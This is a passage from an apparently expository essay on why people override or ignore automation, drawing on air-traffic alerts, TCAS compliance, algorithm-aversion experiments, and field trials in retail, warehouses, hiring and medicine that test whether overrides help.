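The remaining 57 alerts each involved two real aircraft, but only two of these pairs were too close. Diack and colleagues attribute the other 55 alerts to the system's configuration in one passage and to a habit of the controllers in another. Controllers sometimes closed an aircraft's flight record just before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage. The system could then raise an alert for two aircraft that were safely 1,000 feet apart. Both explanations may be right, since this workaround causes false alerts only in a system that cannot handle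 a closed record.

Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 7 said they inhibited these alarms, and the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it. We cannot tell from the survey whether either group would have missed a real conflict. There were only two true alerts in eleven months, too few to test for a cry-wolf effect even with a perfect record of controllers' behaviour. No incident occurred, perhaps because the controllers had other alerts that were accurate and warned them earlier.

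Other facilities have switched such alarms off. *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2024), a paper for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes an approach control unit that turned off its conflict alert. The system was programmed with different separation distances from the ones the unit used, and technicians could not adjust it. One air traffic service in South America used a telephone ring for every kind of safety alert, and turned the sound off because it would have rung all day.

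Operators who lack the authority to switch an alarm off may deal with it less openly. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention a US facility in the 1990s where someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. They presume the alarm was so disruptive that people risked safety and their jobs to quieten it.

An operator may respond to an alarm without believing it, and the alarm would still count as answered. In one of the FAA's recordings, a pilot asks why he gets low-altitude alerts when he flies an approach exactly as published. The controller replies that the system's map of minimum altitudes has the wrong values, that he has to pass on the alerts anyway, and that he does not know "if or when they'll ever fix it".

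### What timing can show

If no response follows an alert, the alert may have been false, the controller may have already acted, or the controller may have missed a true warning. The FAA's data suggest that an investigator can start to separate these explanations by comparing when the controller acted with when the alert began and ended.

| What the record shows | Likely explanation | What to check next |
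|---|---|---|
| Controller acted before the alert | The alert was redundant | Whether the earlier action had solved the problem |
| No action, and the alert ended within 20 seconds | The situation was resolving itself | Flight plans and tracking errors |
| Controller acted a minute or more after the alert | He was waiting to see what happened, or noticed late | How close the aircraft had come by then |
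| No action, and the aircraft lost separation | He missed the danger, or the alert came too late | Whether at least 20 seconds remained when the alert began |

About 31% of conflict alerts at en route centres lasted no longer than one radar update (12 seconds), too short for a response that began after the alert to have ended it. The delays before controllers' first instructions are harder to interpret. When the first instruction came after the alert, the median delay was about 88 seconds for conflict alerts and 38 seconds for low-altitude alerts, although the second figure comes from only nine cases. Controllers seem to treat low-altitude alerts as more urgent. If they were just slow to notice alerts, the delay would be less likely to depend on the kind of danger.

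The timing of a controller's early action can mislead if the action did not work. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a conflict alert activated in the control tower before the collision, one of nearly half a dozen that evening. The controller told the helicopter to "pass behind" the jet but did not issue the formal safety alert the situation required.

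The controller had reason to think he had already dealt with this conflict. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) explains that the controller expected the helicopter crew to see the jet and keep clear. Controllers at the airport often used this method, called visual separation, and it had worked repeatedly. Allendoerfer and colleagues list alerts during visual separation among the common types of nuisance, because the system does not take into account that the pilots have taken over responsibility. But the helicopter crew may have been looking at a different aircraft. An investigator looking only at the order of events might have classed this alert as redundant.

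Wilson notes that conflict alerts were common at this tower and describes desensitization as a concern. This does not show that false alarms caused the controller's response. The controller was handling 12 aircraft in the last 90 seconds and had told his supervisor that he felt "a little overwhelmed". NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also faults the FAA for not acting on data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport.

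The tower's conflict alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. NTSB (2026) has recommended that the FAA make the alerts reflect severity. The experimental evidence for this is mixed, though the recommendation seems sensible. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their alert. In their first experiment, the middle level sped up responses when the joystick task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, and the hard task is closer to an overloaded controller's situation.

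### Pilots and collision-avoidance instructions

Airliners carry their own alerting system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise control vertical speed. Pilots have less discretion over these advisories than controllers have over conflict alerts. US crews, for example, are expected to follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can definitely see the other aircraft.

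Pilots often fail to follow these instructions correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours. They classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed, and found that in 58% of cases pilots either did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* gives a figure of 34% for opposite manoeuvres alone.

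Some of these pilots were just slow to comply. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the instruction, although pilots were still flying almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. Compliance with instructions to climb or descend improved little over time. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30%, and that about half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed.

A pilot who climbs too gently has followed the instruction, but badly, so lack of practice is a more likely explanation than distrust. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots trained for the less common instructions, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. A manoeuvre in the opposite direction is harder to explain from radar alone. The pilot may have misread the instruction, seen the other aircraft and decided for himself what to do, or still been completing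 an earlier climb.

The measured compliance rate also depends heavily on how researchers define compliance. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that the pilots they studied complied for an average of 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of the same runs. EUROCONTROL has also said that its study was not well suited to determining whether incorrect responses had made flights less safe.

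*The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that some aircraft fly in core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service, or in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions for avoiding it. Radar recordings can identify these flights, but they can't show whether the crew chose the mode deliberately.

Airbus offers one function that reduces the number of resolution advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them. The first addresses a problem much like the controllers' false alerts. An aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude can appear to be heading for another aircraft just above, because TCAS does not account for the planned level-off. If the aircraft slows its climb earlier, TCAS is less likely to issue an advisory.

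Suppressing alarms can create a different risk. TCAS suppresses some warnings near the ground, so pilots there cannot assume they are safe because they get no warning. The Washington collision happened at about 280 feet. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to study whether a newer version of the system could give warnings at lower altitudes.

### A system designed for pilots to leave on

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness and so cannot respond to a warning.

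Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose. If the system had intervened early, it would have interrupted these manoeuvres, and its developers expected that pilots would then switch it off. They therefore made doing no harm the first priority, staying out of the pilot's way the second and preventing collisions the third. The system acts only at the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up already.

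The F-16 system waits until almost no time remains, which raises the share of its activations that are necessary. Most dives that look dangerous several seconds before impact are deliberate, but very few still are at the last moment. The system can wait this long because it flies the recovery itself, so the pilot has to accept that it will sometimes take over the controls. A conflict alert has to come earlier because the controller and the pilot need time to respond.

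The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is strong evidence that it works when it is on, but the number of rescues does not measure how many pilots switch it off.

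## Algorithm aversion and other reasons that lie with the user

Many of the alerts that air traffic controllers ignored were unnecessary, so ignoring them was reasonable. But people also reject systems that would outperform them. Psychologists have repeatedly found this in experiments where they knew the algorithm was more accurate than the participants. If skilled workers behave the same way, a long record of overrides may have little to do with the quality of the automation.

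### Losing confidence after seeing an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a common design. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business school admissions officer. They read real past students' applications and predicted each student's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

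Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another saw only the model's forecasts and their accuracy, a third saw both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the correct value earned a dollar.

Participants in every study would have done better to choose the model. Their errors in the admissions task were 15–29% larger than the model's. In two other studies, where they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, their errors were 90–97% larger. *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data from the larger airline study, reports how many participants in each group chose the model.

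| Forecasts seen in practice | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, reduced the share of participants who chose it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own errors made no significant difference. Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. The re-analysis confirms the original arithmetic, but it uses the same participants, so it does not show whether a new sample would behave the same way. The original studies are better evidence that it would, since the effect appeared in all four that tested it.

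Some of the lost confidence was justified. Participants in the larger airline study who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, while people actually got about 2. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing people err lowered confidence in people in only one. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, seeing it err cut the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

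These figures weaken the case for treating rejection as evidence of a fault. Of the participants who had seen both sets of forecasts, 58% preferred their own, even though the model's had about half the error. If operators in the earlier example of 100 systems rejected sound systems that often, a rejection would raise the probability of misalignment from 20% to at most 30%.

These students and online workers had exactly the same data as the model, though, whereas a refinery operator may have information the model lacks. But skill may also make the problem worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on algorithmic forecasts and did worse as a result.

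In a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour, algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. This gives an admissions office some reason to presume that an algorithm is better than its staff. A process engineer has less reason to presume that a controller is better than its operators, because in Honeywell's survey only half of the controllers that operators left on performed acceptably.

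Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they believe algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes, and suggested telling people when an algorithm does learn. The belief is often wrong, but it is right about an ordinary control loop, whose settings stay the same until somebody changes them. A controller that handled last week's dryer switch badly will probably handle the next one badly too.

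### Letting people adjust the forecasts

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its output. Participants predicted how high-school students had scored on a maths test, knowing that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

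The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In another study with the same task, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, so the model's inaccuracy probably wasn't what put these people off. They seem to have wanted some control over the result. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

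If operators who refused a system accept it once an investigator lets them make trivial changes, their refusal was probably not a response to a serious fault. But allowing changes also produces overrides. In one version of the experiment, participants could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Those who used the model changed 8.5 on average, an override rate of about 43%, although participants who relied on the model generally forecast better.

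It helps to record the size of each override as well as the number of overrides. When Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the comparison with airline passengers, participants who could change ten forecasts freely were much more willing to use the model than those who could change none, but they were no more accurate because their changes were too large. Participants who could adjust every forecast by a small amount did slightly better.

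### Preferring an algorithm to another person

*Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), reports what looks like the opposite result. Participants made an estimate, received some advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

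Logg and colleagues asked participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them the advice "163 pounds" and let them change their answers. They measured weight on advice, which is how far a participant moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between the first guess and the advice. Someone who moved from 143 pounds to 152, for example, gave the advice a weight of 45%. That was the average when the researchers attributed the advice to an algorithm, compared with 30% when they attributed the same advice to other people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when predicting the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. The researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result for attraction, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

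This is partly because these participants never found out how accurate the algorithm was. They were like the people in the 2015 airline study who had no practice, 54% of whom chose the model. In both experiments, people showed little aversion to an algorithm they had not yet seen fail.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of the 2015 studies, people chose between an algorithm and themselves, whereas most of the later studies compared an algorithm with another person. To test the effect of this difference, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and varied the alternative at random. When the alternative was another participant, 88% of participants chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when the alternative was themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, so the gap seems to come from overconfidence in one's own judgment rather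 than dislike of algorithms.

Overconfidence may also be the better explanation for skilled workers. In a further experiment, 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants estimated a weight and made three forecasts about business and world events. The online participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

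The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. I would not put much weight on this result, because it rests on three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December.

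### A system that helps most workers but not the best

An algorithm that outperforms most workers can still make the best workers perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with customer-service staff at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The company gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and drafted replies. The staff could use, edit or ignore each draft.

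On average, the assistant made chats faster and raised customers' ratings, but it had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Among the fifth of staff with the highest ratings beforehand, using it lowered ratings and led more customers to return with the same problem. Staff handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have disrupted how these top-rated staff managed them. They spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages.

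A manager who looked only at the average might accuse a top performer of algorithm aversion for ignoring the drafts, even though ignoring them was good for the customers. The assistant dates from 2023, and a newer one might not have this effect. Still, an investigator should compare the system's performance with that of the workers who reject it before blaming them.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

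*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a simulation that presented air traffic controllers' earlier decisions as automated advice. Sixteen controllers at Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved conflicts between aircraft by hand. A few weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, this time with recommendations. Half of the recommendations repeated the controller's own solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. To disguise the repeated conflicts, the researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers reported that they had not recognised their own solutions.

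The controllers rejected 25% of the recommendations that repeated their own solutions (64 of 256) and 43% of those that repeated a colleague's. The colleague's solutions were also safe, so the difference suggests that controllers turn down some workable advice because they would have solved the problem another way.

The 25% is harder to explain. The experiment used the controller's own solution, which rules out two common reasons for an override: the machine's plan is worse than the operator's, or its style is unfamiliar. Prejudice against machines remains a possible explanation, but controllers may instead solve the same conflict differently from one week to the next, resist advice from anyone, or have found better solutions with practice. The instructions may also have contributed, because they warned that the advice might not be the best solution and encouraged controllers to find their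 own.

The Shannon experiment can't separate prejudice against machines from resistance to advice in general, because no group received the same advice attributed to a colleague. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tried to separate the two by telling five Swedish controllers that some recommendations came from a controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, which left almost no rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same.

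The same paper has better evidence on inconsistency. Fourteen controllers, including trainees, each solved one conflict four times without advice. Ten were consistent all four times by at least one of the researchers' definitions, such as always sending the aircraft they moved behind the other. But Westin reports that controllers varied in details such as which way they turned an aircraft and how far. A controller who chose a right turn in the first week could reject one in the fourth without having any opinion about automation. Westin and colleagues conclude that this variability could have caused the rejections at Shannon. They also note that some of the "own" solutions at Shannon were averages of a controller's several attempts.

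The 25% rate is a useful baseline, though its cause is unknown. If controllers override a quarter of a real system's recommendations, that alone is no reason to suspect the system, since they might override their own decisions as often. The rate comes from a simulation that allowed 15 seconds for each decision, so other kinds of work would need their own baseline.

### Relying less on AI when an evaluator can see it

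Workers may also reject good advice because they worry about how accepting it would look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, the worker saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

A human-resources specialist would later score the workers to help decide who got a second job at double the pay. Workers who learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and were 79.1% accurate. Those who learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched did so in 26.2% of cases and were 76.4% accurate. Both groups had the same AI, so a fault in it cannot explain the difference.

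Almog models the decision as a threshold. Let $p$ be the worker's confidence in his own answer and $\kappa$ the probability that the AI's answer is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when $p \le \kappa$. If he expects a penalty for being seen to switch, equivalent to a loss of accuracy $\lambda$, he switches only when

$$p \le \kappa - \lambda$$

If $\kappa$ is 85% and $\lambda$ is a hypothetical 10 percentage points, a worker who is 80% sure of his answer keeps it, even though the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

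Workers were right to expect a penalty for switching to the AI's answer. Almog later paid some of them to score one another's records, with a bonus that depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. On average, these scorers penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Workers apparently feared looking unsure of their own judgment. When they expected their public feedback to reveal their use of AI, more than twice as many asked for it to mention their confidence in their own judgment.

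Image concerns account for only part of the underuse. A worker who always switched would have been right 85% of the time. Workers whose switching was private fell 5.9 percentage points short of that, and those whose switching was visible fell short by another 2.7 points.

Visibility could also increase reliance if workers thought the evaluator approved of AI. In the model, $\lambda$ would then be negative, and workers would switch even when their own answer was more likely to be right. Override rates are therefore hard to interpret when managers track AI use, unless we know what workers believe their managers want.

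### Status, jobs and blame

In some professions, colleagues or clients think less of people who use automation. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Westin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients gave lower ratings to physicians who seemed to use a computerised decision aid. A doctor may avoid such a system because she fears for her reputation, and that fear may be realistic.

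The evidence that people reject algorithms because they fear for their jobs is weaker. In the 2015 studies, people were more likely to bet on the model over another participant's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. But nobody's job was at stake, and overconfidence would produce the same result. Workers may also avoid a system because it records what they do. Almog cites research by Houeix on taxis in Senegal, where drivers' adoption of digital payments was slower because others could observe the data.

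Liability could encourage workers to override a system if they expect blame for following a bad recommendation, or to comply if they expect blame for departing from it. The controller who had to pass on low-altitude alerts he believed were wrong is an example of the second case. The nearest evidence from the courts is a study by Angelova and colleagues, which found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. Almog points out that this scrutiny rose around re-elections, so the judges' career incentives changed at the same time. Political blame may also affect people differently from legal liability.

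### Telling the causes apart in a log

Algorithm aversion, image concerns and real faults in the system should leave different patterns in a log of overrides. If operators are averse to the algorithm, their overrides should start after they see it make an error and spread to cases it handles well. If they are concerned about their image, overrides should vary with who is watching. If the system has a real fault, overrides should cluster in particular kinds of case, whoever is on shift.

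The experiments on algorithm aversion tested only some of the ways people reject algorithms. Participants in the first 2015 study made a single choice that covered all ten forecasts, so anyone who rejected the model gave up its good forecasts along with its bad ones. An operator who decides case by case might keep using a system for the cases it handles well.

Overrides can also have several causes at once. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a controller overheat a tank, and the operator then distrusts the controller in all conditions. The overrides would begin in one kind of case and spread to others. The earliest would be the best guide to the fault. Some would continue after a successful repair, and these would suggest aversion.

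| Cause | Expected trace | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion after an error | Use falls after an error the operator saw, even in cases the system handles well | The fall, yes, by Dietvorst and colleagues; the spread from case to case, no |
| Overconfidence | The operator rejects a colleague's advice about as often as the machine's | Yes, by Logg and colleagues, with four estimates |
| Inconsistency | The operator handles the same case differently on different days, and overrides show no pattern | Partly, by Westin and colleagues |
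| Difference in style | Overrides rise when the advice is workable but not what this operator would usually do | Yes, in the simulation that Westin describes |
| Image concerns | Overrides rise when an evaluator can see how much the worker relies on the system | Yes, by Almog in a field experiment |
| Job fear | Overrides concentrate in tasks the system could take over, and fall if jobs are guaranteed | Not by the studies above |
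| Liability | Overrides change when the rules about blame change and the system does not | Not directly; the study of judges comes closest |
| Fault in the system | Overrides concentrate in particular kinds of case, whoever is operating or watching | Not by experiment; in the FAA's data, many ignored alerts involved flights that controllers had already coordinated |

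## Testing whether overrides improve the outcome

Investigators can use a log to find where overrides cluster, but not whether the overrides improved the outcome. For that, they would have to compare what happened after each override with what would have happened if the operator had left the automation alone, which statisticians call the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the override stops the automation's choice from taking effect. If an operator rejects a controller's temperature setting and the batch comes out well, the rejected setting might have produced an equally good batch or ruined it.

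Comparing the outcomes of overridden and accepted recommendations does not show whether overrides help, because operators tend to step in when a case is difficult. Suppose 12% of overridden cases turn out badly, against 5% of accepted ones. The overrides could still have improved the outcome if the machine's choice would have failed in 20% of the overridden cases.

Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to test than most, because demand usually doesn't depend on which forecast a company uses. If a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 130 and customers then want 120, the system was off by 20 and the planner by 10. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, compared errors like this for about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make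 a forecast worse, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually helped. Planners who are too optimistic about sales would produce this pattern.

Most overrides change what happens next, so investigators have to estimate what would have happened without them. They can cancel some overrides at random, compare operators who override more with those who override less, ask experts to review the decisions, or test statistically whether the operators had information the machine lacked. Each method rests on different assumptions.

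### Cancelling overrides at random

Suppose the operators of a system override it 2,000 times. A computer lets a random half of the overrides stand and replaces the other half with the machine's original choice. Errors occur in 12% of the cases where the override stands and 20% of the cases where it is replaced. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally difficult, so the overrides appear to have reduced the error rate by 8 percentage points.

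Luck could account for some of that difference. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ cases in each group, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here the interval is 8 ± 3.2 points, or about 5 to 11. With only 100 cases in each group and the same error rates, it would run from about −2 to 18. That range includes zero, so the investigators could not rule out that the overrides had no effect. They would need roughly 330 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points. If operators override 2% of recommendations, the system has to make about 33,000 recommendations to produce those 660 overrides.

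Operators must also keep overriding as they did before. If they know that the computer will cancel half of their overrides, they may make them less carefully or find a workaround. The cases must also not affect one another, which would be hard to guarantee for two control loops that share a steam supply. If an operator has to carry out a plan he has just rejected, he may do it badly, which will make the machine's plan look worse than it is.

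Such a trial would be unsafe wherever a wrong decision can do serious harm before anyone can reverse it. Nobody should test overrides by cancelling a pilot's climb away from another aircraft or a nurse's refusal to give a drug to a patient who has just mentioned an allergy. A plant could limit the trial to reversible decisions and let operators exempt any case they consider dangerous. But operators would probably exempt the cases where they are most confident in their own judgment, so the trial would tend to underestimate how much their overrides improve outcomes.

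### Two retail experiments with opposite results

A car-parts retailer ran an experiment similar to this design, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020). A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the company's merchants could override it and keep them there. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant's decision in the rest.

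The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle. A company that acted on the average alone would abolish all overrides and lose the extra profit they brought from growth-stage products.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found the opposite overall result at a spare-parts chain. These merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without them.

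Kesavan and colleagues break down the results for 17,476 products and 24 merchants in a web appendix. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecasts, scaled so that products sold in different numbers of stores can be compared.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

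The increase for low-margin products could be due to chance, but the reductions for growth-stage and high-margin products probably are not. Profits followed a similar pattern. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin earned the previous year and found that the merchants' changes raised profit in the top three tenths and lowered it in three of the bottom four tenths.

The override rate would not have revealed any of this, because merchants changed the forecast for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones. Their changes to the high-margin products were larger, averaging 17% compared with 13%, and they may have thought harder about those products because more money was at stake.

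In both experiments, merchants helped most clearly with growth-stage products. These have short sales histories, so the algorithm has little to learn from, while a merchant may have heard about demand from suppliers or stores. Growth-stage products can't fully explain why the overall results differ, because only 521 of the products in the later experiment were in that stage and merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins. The results may also differ because merchants in the later experiment corrected an input and left the final calculation to the algorithm, whereas those in the earlier one replaced its decision. Neither experiment tested this directly.

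### Packers who chose a bigger box

In Alibaba Group warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides summarising the study, about three-quarters of the box changes were to a larger box, and packing time increased by about 50%.

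The 50% is hard to interpret, because packers may have switched boxes for awkward orders that would have taken longer anyway. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons for departing from the instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and knows a better solution, for example when they can see that a padded coat won't squash into the prescribed box. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions precisely, for example when everything would fit but only by solving a three-dimensional puzzle.

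Alibaba tried to anticipate the switches instead of forbidding them. Its new algorithm predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. The company randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

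This trial randomised the instructions, not the packers' freedom to ignore them, so it does not measure how many switches were correct. It does suggest that part of the loss came from a mismatch between the instructions and how packers worked. The original algorithm was designed mainly to fill the box, so if the company also cares about packing time, a packer who takes a larger box may be serving a goal the algorithm left out.

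### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Few companies will randomise their managers' decisions, but they can compare managers who often overrule a system with those who rarely do. Hoffman, Kahn and Li made this comparison in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), using 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

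The firms cared about how long workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first few weeks in paid training. The test evidently helped, since new workers stayed about 25% longer after a location adopted it.

When a manager hires a lower-rated applicant, Hoffman and colleagues count one *exception* for each higher-rated applicant left unhired. They divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, with green the higher rating, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant over the four remaining greens makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

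Among 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they had better information.

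The comparison assumes that the managers faced similar applicants and chose to make the apparent exceptions. The data include hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where all the green applicants are less likely to have declined.

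Hoffman and colleagues could also partly check what would have happened if managers had followed the test, because some applicants passed over in one month were hired in a later one. Green applicants hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, although that estimate is imprecise. When managers had hired a red applicant first, the greens they had passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant, and the yellows about 12% longer. People who still want a job after a month of waiting may be unusually keen, which would make the test look more accurate than it is, but the researchers found no link between delay and worker quality.

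Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, even if they were looking for productive workers instead of loyal ones. This comparison uses output per hour, which the data include for about a quarter of hires.

This is fairly strong evidence that the average exception at these firms was a mistake, but weaker evidence about skilled operators. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their errors. A refinery operator, by contrast, often sees the result of an override within the hour. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limiting discretion could do harm where a manager has valuable private information.

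### Blinded review and drug alerts

Hospitals usually can't cancel doctors' decisions at random, but they can ask other experts to judge them afterwards. In a blinded review, the experts see the case as it stood at the time, with the doctor's choice and the machine's unlabeled and in random order. They don't learn how the patient fared, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look foolish. Two or more experts judge each case separately, and the investigator checks how often they agree.

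Blinded review assumes that the record contains what the doctor knew. Suppose a doctor ignores a warning that two drugs interact because the patient has told her that he stopped taking one of them. If she didn't write that down, the reviewers will probably mark her override as an error. Reviewers therefore tend to undervalue private information, which is often the best justification for an override. They can also err in the operator's favour if they share the operator's habits or prejudices.

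Drug alerts are an obvious candidate for such reviews because clinicians reject so many of them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. A 90% override rate doesn't show how many of the overrides were appropriate. If reviewers found that two-thirds were, then clinicians rightly dismissed 60 of every 100 alerts, wrongly dismissed 30 and accepted 10. The hospital would have both too many unnecessary alerts and a serious problem with missed warnings.

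Reviewers learn more if they also record why the clinician disagreed. Singh and colleagues propose five categories:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said that he is not taking his medicine, which is not in his chart |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor has the same information as the system and rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug in this visit |
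| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers him to a specialist |

Only the first involves private information about the patient. In the last, the referral may be the safest thing for that nurse to do even if the recommendation is right, so reviewers who check only whether the machine was correct will miss the reason for the override. Singh and colleagues developed the scheme while working on a live clinical system and have not yet reported testing it. They note that clinicians don't label their own overrides, so someone has to infer the category.

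### A statistical test for private information

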